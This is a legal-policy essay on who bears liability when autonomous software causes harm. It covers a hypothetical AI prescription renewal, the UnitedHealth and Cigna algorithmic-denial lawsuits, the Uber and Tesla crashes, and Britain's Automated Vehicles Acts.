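Suppose the woman with the ulcer lives in rural Utah and uses Doctronic to renew her apixaban in April. The pharmacy records show her usual drug and dose because they don't include the hospital's instruction to stop taking it. The chatbot asks about new medical events, and she mentions "some stomach trouble in March". The system approves the renewal, and three weeks later she has the same serious bleed as before.

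In phase one, a Doctronic doctor reads the chat and approves the renewal before it goes out. A careful doctor would probably have asked about the stomach trouble, so the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor. Doctronic is vicariously liable if it employs the doctor, and perhaps even if the doctor is a contractor. The doctor could also face discipline, because the Division's promise covers only people who merely lend their names.

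In **phase two**, the pharmacy gets the renewal immediately and a doctor reads the chat afterwards. If the doctor reads it the next day and phones the patient, she is probably unharmed. A doctor who reads it then but does nothing is in much the same position as the careless doctor in phase one. If nobody reads it for a month, there may be no careless reviewer to sue, and the patient would have to argue that Doctronic was negligent to wait so long. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, though the state's letter to the board says they must happen "soon after" the system issues a prescription.

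In phase three, there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor ever reads her chat. She would mainly claim that Doctronic was negligent to renew blood thinners without hospital records, or that the software was defective because it didn't ask what "stomach trouble" meant. She could use the state's May memorandum to show that Doctronic knew pharmacy data might miss a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Doctronic could reply that, in the same memorandum, its regulator considered requiring access to records and recommended against it.

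In the second and third phases she would probably sue the named prescriber as well. The old terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, but the renewal went out under this doctor's name and licence, so a court might still find a duty of care. She would find it harder to show what the doctor did wrong, because there is no settled practice for lending a name to an AI system. Her lawyer could argue that no reasonable doctor would do it for thousands of patients without checking any of them. If that argument succeeded, the named prescriber would be a clear example of a liability sink.

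The pharmacist could also be sued, but the claim would be weak unless the pharmacy's records contained some hint of the ulcer. The doctor who first prescribed apixaban is probably not liable. The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell that doctor about the renewal.

Doctronic would have fewer defences than some other vendors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbots, so Doctronic would struggle to use the preemption argument that might protect the maker of LumineticsCore. Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That position may help the company avoid FDA regulation, but the company would then find it difficult to argue in court, as HeartWise did, that only the doctors provided medical care.

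Doctronic could still blame the patient for her vague answer. In Utah, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, and a patient recovers nothing unless the defendants' combined fault is greater than her own. If her losses were $1 million and the jury put 30% of the fault on her, 60% on Doctronic and 10% on the named prescriber, Doctronic would owe $600,000.

### What the arrangement rewards

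Doctronic builds the software and runs the service, so it cannot blame a clinic for misusing its product. If it no longer has its disclaimer and can pay claims, it has a strong reason to refer doubtful cases to a doctor. If a referral costs $20 of a doctor's time and a serious injury costs $1 million, the referral is worth making whenever it lowers the chance of that injury by more than 1 in 50,000.

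But Doctronic saves the $20 immediately, while a claim might arrive years later or never, since the patient may not realise the renewal was a mistake. The company also wants doctors to handle many more patients. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some referrals too cautious. This would help patients if the system learned which referrals were unnecessary, but it could also increase the number of dangerous renewals the system approves.

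Doctronic's doctors have a conflict of interest when they review the AI's decisions. Each disagreement lowers the agreement rate, which must be high enough before the company can cut back on review. An outside reviewer who chose the sample would not have this conflict and, with access to patients' hospital records, would also find mistakes that the company's data cannot reveal.

The promise not to discipline named prescribers gives them a reason not to get involved. A doctor who never looks at a renewal is protected, but one who sees "some stomach trouble" in a chat and phones the patient about it no longer meets the conditions. The Division would be very unlikely to punish a doctor for that call, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it. Utah could instead protect named prescribers who check a minimum number of renewals each week and contact the patient when something looks wrong.

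## Institutions answerable for their own software: the UnitedHealth and Cigna lawsuits

Utah let Doctronic plan openly to reduce doctors' review in stages. Patients accuse UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of America's largest health insurers, of quietly letting software decide which care to pay for, even though their plan documents promised that doctors would decide. Neither case has reached trial, and both companies dispute the central accusation. But judges have let both cases continue on claims that the promised review did not take place. Patients could win on those claims without showing that the software was defective.

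### What the patients allege

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare. These plans cover care after a serious illness or injury, such as a few weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the allegations. A program called nH Predict estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing her with similar patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide how much care to cover, whatever the treating doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. If so, employees who signed denials were giving only nominal review.

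UnitedHealth said in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The company called it a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. So the dispute is mainly about what the tool was for.

The patients also allege that more than 90% of the appealed denials are reversed. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the former insurance executive Potter (2026) described a claim circulating on social media in September 2026 that UnitedHealth's AI has a "90% error rate". The reversal figure cannot establish the error rate across all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If ten of 1,000 patients appeal and nine win, we know that nine denials were wrong and very little about the 990 that were not appealed.

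According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and its maker, naviHealth, in 2019. This is some independent evidence for the patients' account, but an insurer could also increase denials by telling its doctors to be stricter.

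Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler. It flags treatments that do not match pre-set criteria, and a Cigna doctor then denies payment for them in batches of hundreds or thousands. The complaint relies on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica, which cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per request, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, or roughly 44 doctors working full time for the two months.

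Cigna has called the ProPublica article misleading and says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The alleged harms differ too. Cigna's patients mostly complain of unexpected bills. UnitedHealth assesses claims for nursing-home care before or during the stay, so a patient who loses coverage has to pay for the care herself or go without. Some patients in the UnitedHealth case allegedly got worse or died.

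### A promise that doctors would decide

UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about members' care. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the patients argue that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict to make those decisions.

Patients normally have to finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement because of two allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. One was that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal. The other was that it paid the few claims that got near the final level, so that no case ever became ready for a court.

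He then dismissed five of the seven claims as preempted. The Medicare Act overrides almost all state law on Medicare Advantage plans, including much judge-made law. A claim that UnitedHealth had denied care in bad faith, for example, would have made the court decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how these plans make coverage decisions. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because, to decide them, the court only had to compare what the company did with what its own documents said.

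The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota applied the same distinction in March 2026 when deciding which records UnitedHealth must hand over. The patients are entitled to documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much money it expected to save, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. They are not entitled to the source code or the underlying data, because a contract claim about who made the decision does not depend on either. The patients therefore do not have to identify a specific flaw in the software, which many plaintiffs in Mello and Guha's study of software injury cases lost for failing to do.

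The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the ruling as an opening for other lawsuits that challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract. But an insurer could easily respond by deleting the sentence about physicians. Federal rules would still require a suitable clinician to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical need, but a member could no longer sue for breach of that promise.

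### "Pushes the button"

The Cigna case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, involves health plans that people get through an employer. A federal statute, ERISA, governs most of these plans and makes whoever runs them a fiduciary, who must follow the plan's terms and act in members' interests. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had followed this term because its doctors used PxDx.

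Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and found that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret it. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. He was assuming that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked that way. He still took a much stricter view of what counts as review than the Alabama court did in the HeartWise case, where it was enough that the contract left the final decision to the doctors.

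| Case | Claims that survived | Claims dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* (UnitedHealth) | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith | Unjust enrichment; insurance bad faith; three claims under state statutes |
| *Kisting-Leung* (Cigna) | Breach of fiduciary duty, for three of six patients; unfair competition, for two | Unpaid benefits, for all six |

Three of the Cigna patients lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show it had been used on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these three had no such letters. The patients suspected Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. Hospital patients harmed by an autonomous decision could have the same difficulty if their records do not show which decisions the software made.

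Both cases are moving slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth until October 14, 2026, to disclose their experts. They had not yet asked the court to certify a class, which would let them represent other members. One of the named patients, William Hull, died in February, according to *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Substitute Parties* (2026). Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in its case. In August the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the patients' class-certification motion, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court's existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A third insurer, Humana, faces a suit that it has called "nearly-identical" to *Lokken*. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let part of that suit continue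 in August 2025, in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

### What a wrongful denial costs the insurer

Even a patient who proves that a denial was wrong may recover very little. ERISA lets members sue for the benefits the plan owed them and for remedies such as an order to change how the plan handles claims. It generally does not let them recover damages for an injury the denial caused, and it preempts most state-law claims that would allow such damages.

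The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). After one of the patients, Ruby Calad, had surgery, a Cigna discharge nurse decided she did not qualify for a longer hospital stay. Calad went home, developed complications and returned to the hospital. The Court held unanimously that ERISA barred her claim under a Texas statute that required health plans to use ordinary care in such decisions. She could have asked a court to order coverage, or paid for the extra days herself and claimed the money back.

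Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses to cover $5,000 of care for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them appeal and win. The insurer pays those 100 the $500,000 it already owed them and keeps the other $4.5 million. If a doctor had caught all 1,000 mistakes in advance, the insurer would have paid the full $5 million plus the doctor's salary. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to automate denials but no comparable reason to make them accurate, whereas a clinic whose software wrongly renews a blood thinner might have to pay for the resulting bleed.

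Other pressures work against this. Regulators can penalise insurers, courts can make them pay a winning member's legal fees under ERISA, and employers can switch insurers. In many employer plans the employer pays the claims and the insurer only administers them, so the employer gets much of the saving.

The patients in *Lokken* have a theory of damages that could cost UnitedHealth more. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for review by clinicians and did not get it. Each member's loss might be small, but if a million members had overpaid by $5 a month, UnitedHealth would owe $60 million for each year. Most of the money would go to people the software never harmed, and a patient who went without care would get little more than anyone else.

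UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts will not re-examine a price that a company has filed with its regulator. In September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed the company to add this defence, over the patients' objection that it had waited too long. She did not decide whether the defence was valid.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Even before SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, California barred anyone but a licensed physician or another competent professional from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The surviving unfair-competition claim against Cigna rests on that earlier law. SB 1120 expressly applies the rule to AI. Software may help to review requests, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The American Medical Association (2024) reported that California was the only state to pass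 such a law in 2024, while bills in Oklahoma and New York would have let AI approve care but required a physician to review refusals. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own restrictions in 2025.

Requiring review only for denials makes sense. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, so the insurer will look for those mistakes anyway.

Many patients fall outside these laws. Judge Drozd held that ERISA did not expressly preempt California's older rule, because ERISA lets states regulate insurance. But ERISA also stops states from treating employers as insurers when they pay their workers' claims themselves, and well over half of Americans with employer coverage are in these self-funded plans. Medicare Advantage members are probably outside the state laws too, because Judge Tunheim found that federal standards displace state rules on how those plans decide claims.

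The laws could also produce many reviews in name only. An insurer can comply on paper by putting a doctor's name on each denial, and the cheapest way to do that is to give the doctor almost no time to review it. Some statutes are written to prevent this. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation, and Arizona's law requires independent medical judgment. Judge Drozd's ruling suggests that courts may examine how a review was actually done, but patients cannot easily find that out before they sue.

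Regulators could ask insurers how long reviewers spent on each denial, whether they opened the file, and how often they overruled the software. A reviewer who overrules one proposed denial in 1,000, when patients win most of their appeals, is probably not reviewing much. A minimum review time alone would be a poor test, because a doctor can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. The AMA has proposed changes that would make the review harder to fake. It wants a physician in the relevant specialty to review each proposed denial and to give the treating doctor a chance to discuss the case first. It also wants insurers to publish their denial and appeal rates.

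### When the software errs and no employee does

The insurers made specific promises about who would decide, but a hospital patient usually has no such promise to rely on. If the software harms her and no employee was careless, she needs a court to treat the software's error as the hospital's own.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) looks at first like a precedent for this. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the discount and suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the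 airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The ruling makes it hard for an institution to deny responsibility for its software, but it has no binding force, even in Canada. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than treating the chatbot as a careless employee. It did so without much evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, so a hospital that could show months of careful testing might win under the same rule. The error was also easy to prove because the correct answer was on the airline's website, whereas experts often disagree about the right treatment for a patient.

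*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's liability instead. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She saw no reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants.

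A patient could borrow the argument from *Mobley* that a company which delegates a decision makes the recipient its agent. But the statutes in that case expressly cover an employer's agents, and an employer can violate them without being careless if its methods screen out a protected group. Malpractice law has no equivalent provisions, so although a hospital might be vicariously liable for a vendor that acted as its agent, the patient would normally still have to show that the vendor did something wrong.

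Courts could go further and compare the software's output with what a reasonable clinician would have done. A pharmacist who read a hospital's instruction to stop a blood thinner but renewed it anyway would be negligent, and the clinic would have to pay even if it had hired him carefully. If the clinic owes nothing when software makes the same mistake, it can cut its liability by replacing the pharmacist, even if the software is no safer.

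The main objection is that negligence is a judgement about people, and software cannot be careless. This objection is not very strong, because courts already judge people by their conduct and not by how hard they tried. It is harder to decide what to compare the software with. Software may make fewer mistakes than pharmacists overall but occasionally make one that no pharmacist would. Judging each case separately would make the clinic pay for that mistake without counting the ones the software avoided, although the clinic would also face fewer claims.

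### The duty to watch the software

Institutional negligence concerns the hospital's own conduct, so a court does not have to decide whether software can be careless. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a cast. His toes became swollen, dark and cold, and surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate part of the leg.

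The court upheld a verdict against the hospital. It said the jury could have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses to recognise the danger, or that it should have required the doctor to consult a surgeon. If the doctor failed to act on a warning, the nurses should have told the hospital's administrators. For AI, this suggests that a pharmacist who notices a run of bad renewals needs to be able to report them to someone with the power to switch the system off.

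Later courts turned *Darling* into a list of duties. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said hospitals must maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee patient care and enforce adequate rules. It also required the patient to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem.

That requirement makes it especially important for hospitals to monitor their software. A hospital that never checks its software can say that it didn't know about the errors, and a patient then has to prove that a reasonable hospital would have looked. There is growing evidence that it would. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that systems did not always perform in practice as they had for regulators. It describes radiology systems that became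 substantially less accurate in hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. A hospital would therefore be unwise to rely entirely on the vendor's trial.

Conteh and colleagues also found that continuous monitoring was underused, which could help a hospital argue that it did as much as its peers. But the court in *Darling* refused to treat common practice as conclusive and let the jury consider state regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, helped publish voluntary guidance that recommends local testing and continued monitoring of AI. A patient's lawyer could use this guidance in much the same way as the standards in *Darling*. A hospital's own AI policy could also count against it if the policy required monthly checks and nobody did them.

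The checks also have to be likely to find mistakes. Suppose a hospital's system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in ten of them. If a pharmacist checks a random 5%, the sample has only a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Checking every blood-thinner renewal for patients who have recently been in hospital might find more of the mistakes with less work.

Once the hospital finds a dangerous error, it has to decide quickly whether to restrict the system or turn it off. If it did nothing, a patient harmed two months later would have a strong claim. The first patient harmed would have a much weaker claim if the hospital had chosen the system carefully, tested it and received no earlier warning.

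## Self-driving cars: two American crashes and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Road traffic law has gone further than medical law in settling when responsibility passes from a person to the company behind a machine. Britain legislated on this in 2018 and 2024, while American courts and prosecutors have worked it out case by case. In two of the best-known American crashes, the person meant to be watching the road was looking down.

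### The safety driver and Uber

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's software, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Once it calculated that a crash was unavoidable, its design ruled out emergency braking and left any last-second response to Vasquez. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before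 it.

The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, named her inattention as the probable cause. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, as Fortune (2019) reports, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

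Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. The governor barred it from further testing in the state.

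Uber paid the family and lost its testing ground, but its employee, Vasquez, was the one convicted of a crime, which makes her a fair example of what Elish called a moral crumple zone. At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen eventually. Both points are reasonable. Vasquez could have watched the road, unlike someone expected to find an error hidden in a model's training data. But she could have prevented only this crash, whereas Uber could change every car it had. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

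### Benavides v. Tesla

The second crash led to a jury verdict against the manufacturer. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

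*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out facts that weaken both sides' cases. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

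Tesla also had reason to know how McGee drove. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which the system issues to inattentive drivers. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carry on using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to its manual, the steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane rural road.

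At trial the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features. It should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. The damages worked out as follows:

| | Total loss | Tesla owes |
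|---|---:|---:|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |

McGee's share of the compensatory damages would have been about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, but the punitive award would more than cover any shortfall.

In a motion to throw out the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

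### The arguments on appeal

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla say that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. They also argue that manufacturers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding three more.

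This is a serious argument about out-of-lane braking, but a weaker one about restricting where Autopilot works, because Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable and listed them in the manual. Tesla has a better point about causation. The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. The jury had to believe that Autopilot had made him more willing to look away, which is plausible but hard to prove in an individual case.

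The size of the punitive award may be easier to attack. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla says the cap should apply to its share of those damages, which would limit the award to about $128 million. If the cap applies to the victims' total losses, the limit is about $387 million, well above the $200 million awarded. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had died in committee in March.

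The verdict is weak evidence of how often manufacturers will lose. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver who sued had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so jurors could not hold the driver's behaviour against them. Patients are usually in the same position, since nobody expects them to supervise the software. Other suits never reach a jury. Tesla settled one over a fatal 2023 crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

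The strikeouts may matter most for medical AI. After *Benavides*, a patient's lawyer will want to see the vendor's logs of how long doctors spent on each approval, and ask what the vendor did in response. That gives vendors a reason to act on signs of inattention, but some might stop keeping the logs instead.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

British law tries to spare victims this kind of litigation. Drivers in Britain must carry insurance for injuries they cause to others, but a victim normally has to show that the driver was careless. If software was driving, there may be no careless driver, and the victim would have to bring a product liability claim against a car company.

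Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the victim can claim from the vehicle's insurer instead. The victim has to show that an automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driver's seat can claim too.

The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the victim, must prove fault or a defect, and it has engineers and lawyers to help. If it can't prove either, it bears the loss and passes it on in premiums, so the risk of an unexplained error falls on car owners rather than victims.

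The insurer can reduce a payment if the victim was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened solely because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. If an accident results from tampering with the software, or from failing to install an update that the policyholder knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the policy can exclude the policyholder's own injuries, but the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian.

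The Act does not define "caused". The courts will have to decide, for example, whether a car has caused an accident if it drives perfectly and a child runs out in front of it.

### Who answers for the driving

The 2018 Act covers compensation, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the rest, including who is responsible for keeping the system safe and who can be prosecuted for how the car drives.

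Under the Act, a company that wants its car to count as self-driving must get it authorised. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. The car must also be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can step in immediately. This requirement would exclude both the Uber test car and McGee's Tesla, because each depended on a person watching the road. A safety driver in Vasquez's position would therefore still be legally responsible for watching. The Act helps people like her only by making it harder for a company to call a car self-driving while relying on somebody's constant attention. It also creates offences for marketing that could confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself.

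Each authorised car has an **authorised self-driving entity**, a company such as the carmaker or software developer that must keep the car up to the standard for as long as the authorisation lasts, including after software updates. The government has to be satisfied that the company is reputable, competent and financially sound. It can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The company owes these duties to the regulator, but the Act does not make it automatically liable to an injured person, who still relies on the insurer.

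Some cars will need a person on board who can take over. While the car drives itself, this "user-in-charge" cannot be convicted of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

If the car meets something it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the user to take control within a set period. The user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to respond. The car keeps driving itself during that period, and the user's immunity continues. When the period ends, the user is responsible for driving again. If the user has not responded, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping normally gives drivers at least ten seconds. McGee, who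 was looking at the floor, had 1.65 seconds after Autopilot shut off.

Other cars, such as driverless taxis, will have nobody in charge. A licensed operator must watch for problems during the journey and respond to them, while the authorised entity remains responsible for the system. Passengers have no duty to supervise.

| Who is watching the road | Responsible for the driving | What the victim must prove |
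|---|---|---|
| A driver, with software assisting | The driver | Usually that the driver was careless |
| Nobody, but a user can take over | The authorised entity, until a transition period ends | That the self-driving car caused the accident |
| Nobody on board | The authorised entity and licensed operator | That the self-driving car caused the accident |

Only part of this is in force. The insurance rule has been law since April 2021, but it originally applied only to cars on an official list, and the list was still empty when Parliament passed the second Act in May 2024. That Act takes effect in stages. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Courts have therefore not yet tested the user's immunity or the transition demand.

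### Handing a patient back to a doctor

The closest medical equivalent to a transition demand is a referral, as when Doctronic's system passes a doubtful renewal to a doctor. Under a rule like Britain's, the vendor or the institution would remain responsible for the patient until the doctor had received a clear alert and had enough time to deal with it.

In one way this should work better in medicine than on the road. A driver may have ten seconds to understand an unfamiliar situation, but most prescription renewals can wait a day, so the doctor has time to open the chart, ring the patient, and ask a colleague.

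It is harder to decide what the system should do while it waits. A car that cannot cope can usually stop. For the 71-year-old woman with the bleeding ulcer, stopping her blood thinner might cause a stroke, and continuing it might cause another bleed. A short supply of tablets is a sensible compromise for many drugs, but it could be the wrong choice for her. Somebody has to work out a safe fallback in advance for each group of drugs and patients. If there isn't one, that is a good reason to require human review from the start.

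A system can issue a transition demand only if it recognises that something is wrong. Uber's software never correctly identified what it had detected, and the renewal system in the woman's clinic cannot read the scanned letter with the instruction to stop the drug. The British rule handles this well because responsibility does not pass to the user if the car makes no demand. If the same rule applied to medicine, a doctor who never received a referral would not be responsible for the renewal, and the vendor could not argue afterwards that a doctor had been available. This would help the doctors in Utah who let their names be used for renewals they never see.

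Vendors would be tempted to refer too many cases, since each referral would move the risk to someone else. Suppose a system handles 1,000 renewals a day and refers 280 of them, about the rate in Utah's pilot, to one doctor who works seven hours. The doctor has 90 seconds for each, and these are the difficult cases. A regulator would have to treat referrals like these as a failure of the system and leave responsibility with the vendor, just as a transition demand should not shift responsibility to a car's user if it gives them no time to respond.

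### An insurer and a named company for medical AI

A legislature could require every autonomous medical system to have an insurer that pays patients directly. The woman would have to show that the renewal caused her bleed, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer would pay her and then argue with the clinic and the vendor about the scanned letter. It would handle many similar claims, so it might notice a pattern that no single patient could. It could also charge more to cover a system that injures more people, unlike a no-fault fund with a flat levy.

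Who bought the policy would matter a great deal. British car owners buy the insurance, and the equivalent buyer for medical AI might be the clinic. If the clinic's insurer could recover only from someone who would have been liable to the patient, it would face the same legal obstacles as the patient. For example, if federal law blocked a claim against the vendor by the man whose diabetic eye disease LumineticsCore missed, it would presumably block the insurer's claim too. He would be paid, which is a large improvement for him, but the clinic would bear the cost through its premiums, and the vendor would lose money only if clinics stopped buying the test. Making the vendor buy the insurance would avoid this, although a vendor is less able to check whether each clinic uses its system properly.

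An authorised entity would be fairly easy to create. Regulators already know who makes a medical device, and Digital Diagnostics has volunteered for a similar role. The main change would be a continuing duty to show that the system is safe after each update and in each kind of clinic. A hospital or telehealth company could be the licensed operator, responsible for monitoring the system in use, while a company like Doctronic would be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator.

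The standard would need more work for medical AI. A regulator can compare a car's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, with some allowance for roads and weather. Eye screening has a reasonably clear equivalent because specialists can grade the same photographs as the system. A system that answers any medical question has no such benchmark, and a high average score could hide a small group of patients for whom it is dangerous.

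### A crash is easier to see

The greatest difficulty in applying the British system to medicine is that its insurance rule starts with an accident. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually in front of witnesses, and the car records what its sensors detected. Herzberg was walking across a road when the car hit her, so nobody had to ask whether she would have suffered the same injuries without the crash.

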